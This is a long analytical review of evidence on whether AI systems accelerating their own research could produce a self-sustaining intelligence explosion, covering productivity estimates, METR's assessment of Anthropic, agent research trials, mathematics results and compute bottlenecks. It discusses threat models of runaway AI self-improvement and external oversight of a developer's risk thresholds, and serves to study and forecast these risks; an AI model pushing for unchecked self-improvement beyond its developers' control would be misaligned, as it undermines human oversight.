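Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on how much each ECI point adds to productivity, so they make a rough estimate from a survey. In early 2025, studies hadn't shown that AI tools made software engineers faster, and one influential study found that the tools slowed them down. By spring 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude models gained 16 ECI points over roughly this period, and a fourfold rise over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. To reach the threshold,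 productivity would have had to rise about 12-fold.

The 9% figure is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their gains. Research also needs computing power, so total research output rises less than staff productivity does. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If the effect of staff on research matches that share, making staff four times as productive raises output only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per ECI point.

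However, an average over 16 points can hide a rise within the period. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The latest models could be adding much more than 9% per point, with the earlier ones having added almost nothing.

The 15% threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. The table shows the threshold recalculated with the other published rates that Cunningham and colleagues list, still using their threefold growth in research effort.

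| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | First phase of training, small models | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | First phase of training, largest models | 18% |
| 3-fold | First phase of training, published models | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | Whole development process | 13% |
| 10-fold | Whole development process | 7% |

The estimated 9% would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration at the highest rate, but less than a quarter of the required amount at the lowest. The conclusion that the loop is still too weak therefore depends on the rate, which researchers outside the companies can't measure well.

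### A gap of five to ten times

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger than it is now to set off an intelligence explosion. A second method from Cunningham and colleagues, which doesn't rely on people's opinions of their own productivity, can produce the same five- to tenfold gap.

The method uses companies' spending. A better model makes every copy of an AI researcher more useful, so its effect on research depends on how much a company spends on running those copies. Estimates from 2023 imply that one more ECI point helps as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the old model. If running AI systems takes a tenth of a company's research budget, one more point raises total research effort by 1.5% to 3%, which is a tenth to a fifth of the 15% threshold.

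The tenth is only an illustration, because companies don't publish this share. The actual share may be rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI systems for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If running AI systems took half of the research budget, one more point would add 7.5% to 15%, and the upper figure is about what the loop needs. A five- to tenfold gap can therefore close without each copy becoming more useful, if companies find it worthwhile to run many more copies.

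However, if companies run many more AI researchers, research effort grows faster than the threefold a year on which the 15% threshold is based. If effort quadruples each year while efficiency still only triples, the threshold rises to about 19%. More AI labour therefore closes the gap only if it also makes efficiency grow faster.

The estimate that one point is worth 15% to 30% more copies is also weak. It combines two studies that used different tasks and models, all now old. The calculation assumes that companies divide their budgets well, so that an extra dollar yields the same amount of research wherever they spend it. A company that has only just learned to use AI researchers may be spending too little on them, in which case the calculation understates their value.

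A survey of technical workers by METR (2026) suggests a similar gap. Respondents estimated that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The frontier ECI score was rising by about 14 points a year, so these answers imply a gain of about 3% per point, a fifth of the threshold. Respondents forecast that the multiplier would reach 2.5 by March 2027, which implies a gain of only about 1.6% per point if the score kept rising at the same rate. But the survey covered technical workers in general, not the staff of leading AI companies, who can use the best models first.

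### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks, so weak AI researchers can't replace a strong one through numbers alone. Progress accelerates only if the returns to efficiency and the returns to capability are both above 1. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power can do on tasks AI can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can perform.

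Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of research effort brings about 1.07 doublings of efficiency, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate compares growth in efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in the number of staff at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year.

The test of capability starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more training computation, so software alone would double the horizon about every 285 days. He uses the time people take on METR's 96 tasks to estimate that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If half of all research work required people, that share would fall to 20% after one doubling, 8% after two and 3.2% after three.

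As the share of human work shrinks, the same researchers can support a much larger research effort. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the maximum effort they can support 11-fold, or about 3.45 doublings (95% range 0.60 to 8.22). Capability therefore passes its test by a much wider margin than efficiency does, though not with certainty.

This result depends on how well METR's tasks represent AI research. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the time horizon and none that are longer. But models fail many short tasks, and some research is hard because it needs good judgement rather than a lot of time. Anthropic has more relevant data. Tadepalli reports that Favaro and Wright (2026) sorted the company's research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one, but published only the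 totals.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. In 49% of them, both the capability condition and the efficiency condition held, which meant a software intelligence explosion. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. He warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the input ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the simulations.

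The central estimate for efficiency combines four sources that disagree widely. The table shows what each would imply alone.

| Source of the efficiency estimate | Gain per year | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computation to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computation to train image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
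| Language-model training, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

Three of the four estimates are above 1. The lowest leaves out gains that grow with scale, including those from the transformer, so it is a poor measure of total progress. But the first, which Tadepalli considers the closest to the right input for the model, covers a small set of AI systems over about a year and a half.

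The result also depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts only staff. Cunningham and colleagues also include computing power for experiments and assume that effort triples each year. With that growth rate, Tadepalli's figure falls from 1.07 to about 0.84, which is too low to meet the efficiency condition. Both figures rest on reasonable choices, so the evidence can't show whether AI meets the condition.

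Tadepalli's model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of chips for experiments limits progress. It also treats superhuman judgement about which research to pursue as just another efficiency gain, which may understate its importance.

### What METR found at Anthropic

These calculations estimate the strength of the loop from its parts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead examines whether one company's progress has sped up. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. The team also reviewed data on staffing, training computation and the benchmark scores of unreleased models.

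METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for wider uncertainty, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports both ranges.

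METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the current acceleration. It roughly estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although Lorica notes that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, and METR saw only early signs that AI systems would soon make larger contributions on their own.

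If faster growth in computation isn't responsible for the speedup, algorithmic progress must have accelerated by much more than a factor of two. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year and training computation grew fourfold, for a combined 12-fold gain. Progress at 1.9 times that pace would give a 112-fold gain each year. If computation still grows only fourfold, efficiency has to improve 28-fold a year, which is about three times the old rate because three years of tripling gives a 27-fold gain.

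Such a large change is possible, but its size is a reason to take METR's caveats seriously. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and was only 1.4 when it included models from other companies. With 1.4, the same calculation would give an eightfold yearly gain in efficiency, which is much easier to believe.

The lower figure could mean that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with competitors, which wouldn't be evidence of a stronger loop. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, making the later pace look faster. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, also report that the speed-up may apply only to tasks that software can grade. If so, AI could be improving quickly at benchmark tasks but more slowly at the less clearly defined parts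 of research. Infobae adds that METR's figure could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

Employees' own estimates of AI's help are far larger than the change in the company's pace.

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Value of work, in METR's survey of technical workers | 1.4- to 2-fold |
| Speed of work, in the same survey | 3-fold |
| Productivity reported by Anthropic staff in spring 2026 | 4-fold |
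| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | 8-fold |
| Productivity reported by Anthropic staff using its newest internal model | about 12-fold |
| Pace of Anthropic's progress on benchmarks | 1.9-fold |

An engineer who writes code eight times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish, and having eight times as much code doesn't make a company advance eight times as fast. METR treated the 12-fold figure, which came from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and question framing.

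Judging by the polls, the gain per ECI point might be rising. According to The Indian Express, the 12-fold figure is double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At 15% per point, productivity doubles every 4.5 points. If the newest model were less than 4.5 points better than Mythos 5, the polls taken literally would put Anthropic above the threshold. The company hasn't published the scores needed to check this, and a gain for staff still isn't an equal gain for research.

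### Whether METR and Anthropic disagree

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR's finding two months later mostly concerns a different question, although it seems to contradict Anthropic's report.

METR's figure of 1.9 times the old rate covers the whole speed-up, while Anthropic's statement concerns only the part due to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of that 90% increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is less than double.

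The estimates also cover different models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Anthropic's later documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, excluding the newest unreleased models that METR counted. Either a growing acceleration or a few unusually strong recent models could explain this sequence, and a single year of data can't show whether the acceleration is sustained.

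The central estimates are therefore compatible, but METR's 95% range includes values that would contradict Anthropic. Assuming the same 80% share, AI would have raised the pace 1.4-fold at the bottom of that range and 2.4-fold at the top.

METR and Anthropic disagree more clearly about how close Anthropic was to its own early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

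Outsiders can't determine how strong the compounding is, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so increase the risks. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

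METR's finding is also consistent with the estimates that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose AI assistants raise one company's research output by 70% and newer models add nothing more. Its progress speeds up, then slows again as research gets harder, unless the company keeps adding staff and chips. At a second company, each new model raises research output by more than the last. The two companies could look the same after a year, but only the second company's acceleration would be self-sustaining. Anthropic's staff and computing power also grew throughout the period, whereas the test for self-sustaining acceleration holds them fixed.

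Still, METR's result is harder to reconcile with the most pessimistic estimates. A gain of 1.5% per ECI point would suggest that AI had barely affected total research output, so it would be surprising to find that it had raised a company's pace by 70%. The result also exceeds the forecast of the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who, according to thezvi, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

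### Why the estimates differ and what would narrow them

| Estimate | What it describes | Condition for self-sustaining acceleration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Research fully automated, chips fixed | r above 1 | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Research today, with people and AI | 15% more research per ECI point | about 9% |
| Tadepalli | Automation that keeps advancing, staff and chips fixed | Both returns above 1 | 1.07 and 3.45 |
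| METR | Anthropic's pace in the year to October 2026 | None, since it measures pace only | 1.9 times the earlier pace |

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because these estimates measure different things. Ho and Whitfill's values and the 9% from Cunningham and colleagues can both be right, because the loop can be too weak to sustain itself today and still become self-sustaining once AI systems do nearly all of the research.

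The remaining disagreement is largely about how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. This rate is the numerator in the formula for r, sets the threshold per ECI point, and determines whether Tadepalli's weaker condition holds. Tadepalli calculates that knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

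AI companies could supply much of this information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much computation they have used to train models since 2024 and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems. Tadepalli needs to know how much the cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen, since that determines how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run.

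Better efficiency data would not show how much a more capable model adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues had to rely on a survey for this, and they suggest a randomised trial to measure the productivity gain from extra capability. A company could, for example, give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare how much progress they make with the same computing power. One difficulty would be measuring how much the models differ. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

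## Whether AI systems can find breakthroughs themselves

If AI systems can improve a known method but can't find its successor, even a strong feedback loop only speeds up progress until each method reaches its limits. The wait for the next method stays as long as before. If AI systems can also find new methods, the loop would shorten that wait too.

Suppose researchers need two years to find each new method and two more to refine it and get most of its gains. If AI makes refining ten times faster but doesn't help find new methods, the cycle shrinks from 4 years to 2.2, so progress is less than twice as fast on average. It also becomes uneven, with about ten weeks of rapid gains followed by a two-year wait. If AI speeds up both steps tenfold, the whole cycle takes less than five months.

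The search for breakthroughs matters most if a few big changes supply most of the gains, as Gundlach and colleagues found, and less if the gains come from many small changes, as Genewein and colleagues think.

### Narrow and broad gains

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ability that a single capability score combines. Narrow abilities help AI systems improve algorithms and may grow fastest on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as making code run faster. Broad abilities raise economic output. The feedback loop needs only narrow abilities, so AI could accelerate algorithmic progress without becoming much more useful elsewhere.

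They express this as a sum of two numbers. The first is the strength of the loop, or how much a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement. The second is how much the same 1% changes the effect of better algorithms on broad abilities. Broad abilities accelerate only if the sum is above 1. For example, algorithms accelerate if the loop has a strength of 1.2, but if each 1% improvement also weakens their effect on broad abilities by 0.3%, the sum is 0.9 and growth in broad abilities slows.

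Cunningham and colleagues find it plausible that AI agents will make measurable improvements to algorithms but remain weaker at major breakthroughs, such as a way for models to learn efficiently in new environments. However, they add that a system trying only to raise a benchmark score might discover an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps learning after release, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. They estimate that each ECI point adds 9% to research, against the 15% needed, but this estimate treats capability as one number, so it can't show which outcome is more likely.

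### Ideas within reach

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples faster than a person but reaches only the lower branches. The apples are possible improvements to an algorithm. The model's main equation is:

share of ideas left = p × e^(−hH − mM) + (1 − p) × e^(−hH)

Here p is the share of ideas the agent can find, H and M are the amounts spent on humans and machines, and h and m are how quickly each finds ideas. Only humans can find the ideas in the second term.

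For example, suppose that agents can reach 60% of the ideas, that a million dollars of human work finds half of the remaining ideas, and that a million dollars of agent work finds 90% of the ideas within the agents' reach. The table shows the share of ideas found.

| Budget | Agents only | Humans only | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 54% | 50% | 58% |
| $2 million | 59% | 75% | 79% |
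| $3 million | 60% | 88% | 90% |

Agents are ahead of humans at first but then stop making progress. The best mix spends about $540,000 on agents and the rest on humans, which saves about $260,000 of human work at any of these budgets. Running the agents again adds little, because they have already found most of the ideas they can reach. Each new generation of agents therefore brings a one-time gain, and then progress returns to the human pace. In the C × A equation, by contrast, extra AI researchers can do everything a human researcher can.

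Cunningham and Shetty estimate that as of March 2026, agents could add about a week of professional work to well-studied optimisation problems, though elsewhere they say about a month. They call this a very loose reading of the evidence.

In a second version of the model, each generation's discoveries extend the next generation's reach. This process sustains itself only where ideas are dense enough that a small increase in reach brings in enough new ideas to extend reach by more the next time. Agents could therefore stall at a gap between the last refinements of one method and the first ideas for another, until humans got past it. The model leaves out two effects that would help: agents also make human researchers faster, and human discoveries create new ideas within the agents' reach.

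### Better at refining code

AI systems have become much better at refinement. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026.

A large speed-up doesn't require a deep idea. Cunningham and Shetty cite a benchmark in which an agent made one program 142 times as fast, mainly by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to an existing library. The possible gain depends partly on how inefficient the original code is.

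Gains have been smaller where experts had already done much of the work. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent spend two days improving training code he had tuned himself. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these changes, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking research.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, allows a closer comparison with people. METR (2026) classified the contest's first 77 records, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. Shallow and moderate ideas made training about 21 times faster, which leaves a further factor of only about 1.5 for deep ideas and breakthroughs.

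Refinement looks almost sufficient on its own here partly because many of the shallow records borrowed ideas already worked out elsewhere. For example, one contributor gained 30% by switching to a newly released library. The contest also started from a transformer, so its records can't show how hard it is to find a replacement for one.

An AI agent shares credit with a person for four of the records. All four imported or adapted existing ideas, and none contained a deep one. METR considers four records too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. About a third of the records after the first 20 used an idea invented in the contest, so four picked at random from those later records would include no such idea about 20% of the time.

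METR (2026) later had agents continue from record 78 on their own. METR estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that people need about $2,500 of work for each further 1% improvement. It then calculated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human would achieve as much as the agent. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,000, so the best agents improved the code by roughly 1% before people became the better investment. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR tested them again, but those from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were real.

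The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* compares these horizons with an estimated $250,000 of total human effort on the contest. It also notes that METR didn't test newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The results fit the apple-picking model, but they cover only agents working alone, and a person with an agent might do much better than either alone.

### Two attempts at open-ended research

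An agent speeding up code has a number to improve, but open-ended research requires choosing what to test, judging whether the evidence is good enough and recognising dead ends. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that new data no longer resemble the data a model expects. Neither paper was public at the time, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

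Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model and separate computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Before seeing any results, 12 collaborators had given a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a weak acceptance.

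Most of the collaborators had also expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but the agents handled nearly all of the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed crashing machines. Their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' early ideas.

The agents did badly once those hypotheses ran into problems. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, often after weak tests. It had about 110 hours left but never tried a new approach, and instead argued that no solution of this kind could exist. An AI reviewer built into the system rejected every draft, but the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

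Cunningham and Shetty suggest that agents are good at improving an existing approach but worse at finding a very different one that works better. The logs from these runs fit that description, since the agents kept making small changes and never started over.

Two cases are very weak evidence of how often agents fail. Even an agent that succeeded half the time would fail both tests in a quarter of attempts. The graders knew an AI had written the papers and had already spent several months answering the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

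The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the grades, because it recurred when the team repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software. But the test provides little direct evidence about breakthroughs. Writing a publishable conference paper is far easier than inventing a method as important as the transformer, and a system that manages week-long projects badly could still occasionally have an excellent idea.

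Other evidence on AI's judgement is more favourable. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Choosing a good next step may be easier than noticing that a project is failing.

### Results in mathematics

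Mathematics is where AI systems have come closest to making breakthroughs themselves, though an early claim of success was wrong. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model had only found solutions others had already published.

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. He had conjectured that the maximum number of pairs of points in a plane that are exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who had pointed out the earlier mistake, put his name to a paper verifying the disproof.

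According to TensorFeed, the disproof applied class field towers, a tool from number theory, to a question in geometry. This is what Weitzman meant by recombination. The model found an unexpected use for an existing tool, which is more than tuning a known method but less than inventing a new tool. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the disproof has already inspired further work in both fields. If the company's own account is right, other researchers gained a useful approach as well as the answer to one question.

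OpenAI then published ten more results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, in high-dimensional geometry, group theory, cryptography and other fields. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000. People wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised the arguments, translating them into a language that lets a computer check every step. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google have announced mathematical advances too.

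That is only about $200 per result, but OpenAI chose which results to publish, so the ten don't give a success rate. Cunningham and Shetty quote a more useful count that the mathematician Terence Tao gave before the May disproof. Tao said that AI had helped solve about fifty Erdős problems and that around six hundred remained, a success rate of roughly 8%. He thought AI had been solving the easiest ones. Willison (2026) reports that in June 2026 Tao still expected people to do the creative parts of mathematics and AI to do most of the technical work.

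OpenAI released further mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. A formal check can show that a proof is correct, but mathematicians need longer to find out whether its method helps with other problems.

These results weaken the claim that AI can only refine what people have already started. They are weaker evidence that AI can find breakthroughs in AI research, where a good idea is much harder to recognise. A computer can check a formal proof cheaply, but METR notes that developers may have to spend millions of dollars on computation to learn whether a new training method works in the largest models. An AI system that relied on quick, small tests could have undervalued even the transformer.

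### Many agents at once

If a single AI system rarely has a new idea, a company could run thousands or millions of copies. Naam reviewed the evidence for this approach in October 2026 and concluded that more agents solve many problems faster but add much less when the problems get harder. In the clearest evidence he found on larger teams, each tenfold increase in agents brought no larger a gain than the last.

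Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually assume far larger gains from adding research labour. Naam says that Chan and colleagues assume doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. The table applies this assumption and three others to larger teams, and leaves out the rising difficulty of research.

| Assumption | Output with twice as many agents | With 100 times as many | With a million times as many |
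|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 2.6-fold | about 570-fold | about 190 million-fold |
| Eth and Davidson's toy model | 2-fold | 100-fold | 1 million-fold |
| Power law with exponent 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Power law with exponent 0.1 | 1.07-fold | 1.6-fold | 4-fold |

One of Naam's figures comes close to the last row. OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. This is weak evidence about discovery, because a chip shortage may have limited the number of experiments, and some of the tokens may have improved each experiment.

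Naam argues that if each tenfold increase in agents adds only a fixed amount of research, the feedback loop can't sustain itself. That holds in the long run, but progress could still speed up for a while. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 14% more research than the last, as it did for chips. Suppose also that research output starts at 1 and rises by 0.3 with each doubling, because the same chips can then run twice as many agents. If the first doubling takes a year, the fifth takes about nine months. After that, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the thirteenth takes more than a year.

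The economics writer Noah Smith, who republished the review, doubts that the limits on teams matter much while the underlying models keep improving steadily. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out that many teams of agents are ordinary models with elaborate instructions. Developers could instead train agents to cooperate, and large teams would then be able to do more than today's experiments suggest. Naam accepts that the returns may change and wishes there were more data.

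Average scores can also hide the value of a large team on a single very hard problem. If each agent had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the decisive idea, 100 agents would have about a 1% chance of success and 10,000 would have about a 63% chance. OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents, working together for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids. That is about a hundred years of continuous work for one agent. As Naam says, the number of agents doesn't show how much the extra ones contributed, and measuring that would require a comparison with a smaller team.

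Copies of one model are likely to try similar things, so their chances of success aren't fully independent. Extra copies also can't find an idea that is beyond all of them. And a large team needs a quick, easy way to tell which of its thousands of ideas is right, which AI researchers often lack.

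## Whether computing power and time cap the feedback loop

A large team of AI researchers can test its ideas only as fast as its chips allow, and it has to train a new system before it can benefit from many of those ideas. Computing power and time could therefore cap the feedback loop even if good ideas never ran out.

Cunningham and colleagues separate three uses of computing power: running AI researchers, running their experiments and training the next model. With a fixed stock of chips, a company that runs more AI researchers has less computing power left for experiments and training.

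### Researchers and experiments

Suppose ten researchers have enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and five of those experiments lead to an improvement. If researchers can only find out whether an idea works by testing it, researchers and experiments are perfect complements, and hiring 90 more researchers achieves nothing. But the larger team might use its extra time to weed out bad ideas, so that 20 of the 100 experiments succeed. Thinking would then partly replace computing power. Even so, 100 experiments can't produce more than 100 improvements, or 20 times the original number. That cap disappears only if researchers can also find improvements without running experiments.

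As with weak links in the economy, the cap depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, here between research labour and computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies a standard economic formula to AI research:

research speed = (½ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows how many times faster research becomes when research labour is L times today's level and computing power stays fixed. When σ is exactly 1, research is √L times as fast as today. These figures don't account for ideas getting harder to find.

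| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no cap |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no cap |

The 0.7 figure comes from a study of US factories, and sceptics have used it to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon slow to a stop.

A cap also changes the test for acceleration. If σ is below 1, research effort eventually stops growing however many AI researchers there are. Since each doubling of software takes more effort than the last, progress then slows, even if r is above 1. If σ is above 1, the test is still whether r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be above 1 divided by labour's share of research. Salaries made up roughly a third of the cost of training leading models. If labour's share of research is also a third, r would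 have to be above 3, and Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r are all below 2.

### One set of data, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025) made a first estimate of σ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, computing power and its price. If companies buy much more computing power per employee when it becomes cheaper relative to wages, they can presumably use computing power in place of staff. They estimated σ as the percentage rise in research computing per employee for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing.

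The main version of the estimate puts σ at 2.58, so AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. The second version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, rather than units of computation, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this value is statistically no different from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would be useless without more experiments.

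The answers differ because computation became cheaper while full-size experiments became more expensive. For example, if the price of computation falls to a fifth while the largest training run grows 100-fold, a full-size experiment costs 20 times as much. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing power. Buying far more computation as it became cheaper suggests that it can replace other inputs, whereas spending more on full-size experiments as they became more expensive suggests that companies can't do without them.

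Better algorithms don't remove the second problem. They reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but they also let the company train a more capable model with the same chips. If experiments have to grow with that model to stay useful, the company can run no more of them than before.

Both estimates are shaky. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research used a third as much computation as training at every company in every year, based on one news report about how OpenAI divided its computing budget in 2024. The number of full-size experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Taken literally, a σ of zero would also mean that the companies' rapid hiring added nothing to their research.

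The main estimate varies too. It is 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, 2.3 for DeepMind alone and 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of computation. The last figure implies a cap because it is below 1. In Forethought's formula, though, a σ of 0.89 puts that cap at roughly 300 times the present speed of research, which would hardly matter for the first few rounds of acceleration. Over the next few years, whether σ is close to 1 or close to zero matters more than whether it is slightly above or below 1.

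Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. The main version uses better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. But doing so changed the answer completely.

### How much small experiments can reveal

The disagreement is mostly about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Developers already use scaling laws to predict the results of large runs from small ones. If an experiment that uses a thousandth of the computation of a full-size run is just as informative, a company can run a thousand experiments with the same amount of computation.

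That alone doesn't remove the cap. As Whitfill and Wu point out, a fixed thousandfold saving lets the company run more experiments at the start, but the number still doesn't grow as its models improve. To escape the cap, researchers have to learn from experiments that keep shrinking relative to the largest run. AI systems might make that possible by getting better at extrapolating from small experiments to large ones.

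Forethought argues that if near-full-size experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments that the world can run has fallen significantly over ten years, yet progress hasn't slowed. Companies may have made up for the missing experiments by hiring many more researchers, but that would be evidence that labour can replace such experiments.

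A stronger reply is that some of the progress came from training runs getting larger. The transformer's advantage increased as developers trained larger models, and these gains would run out if the stock of chips were fixed. Chan and colleagues list this among the reasons that estimates of r may be too high.

Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage using only small models of different sizes, so a well-planned set of small runs can reveal that a method will do better at large scale. However, they already knew that the transformer had won.

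Forethought also objects to borrowing σ from other industries. Those estimates come from places where labour per unit of capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would increase AI labour by orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of having more workers but not smarter ones. There is weak evidence that this omission matters. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its median employee.

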